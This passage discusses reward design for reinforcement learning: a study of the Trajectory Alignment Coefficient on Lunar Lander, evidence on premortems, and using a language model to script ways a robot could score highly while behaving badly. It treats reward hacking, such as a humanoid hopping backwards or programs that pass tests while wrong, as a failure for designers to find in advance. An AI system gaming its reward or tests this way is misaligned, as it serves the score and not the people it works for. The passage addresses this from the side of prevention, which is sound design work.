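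Choosing between two rewards is much easier than writing one, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set all eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. Participants watched 15 pairs of clips and had to match the preferences of an expert, played by one of the researchers. Everyone could see the return their weights gave each landing, and six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which updated after every change.

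Agents trained on these six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% for the other five people's rewards (p = 0.042). The difference is large, but the groups are small. The standard error for the group of five was also 0.20. If that is the error across participants, one person's agents must have landed nearly every time and the other four people's hardly ever. If one more person in that group had done as well, its average would have doubled.

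Both groups could see returns. If designers went wrong only because they graded states one at a time and forgot that rewards add up, seeing the returns should have solved most of the problem, but it apparently didn't for most of the comparison group. These participants may also have struggled to track how eight weights affected 15 comparisons, which would fit the results of Ratner and colleagues. Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

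In a footnote, Muslimani and colleagues say they assume that the given features are sufficient to represent the goal, so their study tests only the choice of weights. In principle, a coefficient below 1 could be a sign that a feature is missing. Suppose two car trips are identical in every feature of the reward, but one of them jolts the passengers. The person prefers the smooth trip, but the reward gives both the same return whatever its weights, so the coefficient can never reach 1. The designer would know that something was wrong, but not whether a feature was missing or the person's judgements were inconsistent. She would also need a clip of a jolting car. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recommends collecting varied behaviour for this reason, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards.

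### Imagining that the robot has already failed

In a premortem, a team leader asks everyone to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly and to write down reasons for the failure. The team then uses those reasons to improve the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article. It doesn't require a simulator or a list of features.

According to *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, Klein's article cites only one study, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. Klein wrote that imagining an event had already happened improved people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons, but the study counted the reasons without assessing their quality.

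A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff assessed the quality of the risks that teams identified. It divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and others brainstormed. Expert judges who did not know which method a team had used found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams also found more of the serious problems that planners had missed in the real project on which the exercise was based. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small, with only about 20 teams.

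Other studies mostly measure confidence. In a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, a premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students assessed a plan for responding to a computer security breach. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, working alone or in a group made no significant difference, which is mildly encouraging for designers who write rewards alone. *Improving Planning*, a thesis that tested the method on army cadets in field exercises, reports that it reduced overconfidence and produced more reasons why a plan might fail.

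Lower confidence is useful only if people were too confident, and a premortem might also make someone doubt a good plan. EFCOG, an association of Department of Energy contractors, also favourably reviewed 39 real premortems at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility. But people at the site already thought highly of the method, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

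None of these people was writing a reward function, and a designer would need to change the question slightly. If she imagines only that the library robot has failed, she may think of flat batteries and jammed wheels, which aren't leaks. She could instead imagine that the robot has earned more points than anyone expected and that the library has sent it back. That rules out breakdowns and leads her to think about behaviour that scores well but annoys people.

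A premortem can help a designer find a missing variable, because she can write down anything that occurs to her. It is less useful for setting weights. If she writes "It kept bumping into readers," she learns that she needs a penalty for bumping into people, but not how large it should be. A premortem also would not help with a constraint she knows nothing about, because she has to be able to think of the problem.

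### Searching for gaps before training

A designer could also ask a language model how a robot might earn a high score in ways she would dislike. SWE-ABS, the 2026 method for strengthening programmers' tests, similarly generates wrong programs that pass the existing tests. For a simulated robot, the model could write a short script for each trick. Running the script would give the trick's return without training an agent, as researchers did by hand with the humanoid that hopped backwards. This could save a lot of time, since Muslimani and colleagues observe that most reward design tools, including those based on language models, require too much training for an interactive study.

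The designer has found a leak if a script scores at least as well as the intended behaviour but does something she would reject. The script may also show her a variable she had not considered, such as whether a reader really returned the book. If the model finds no such script, she has learned much less, because it may have picked up people's blind spots from the text they wrote.
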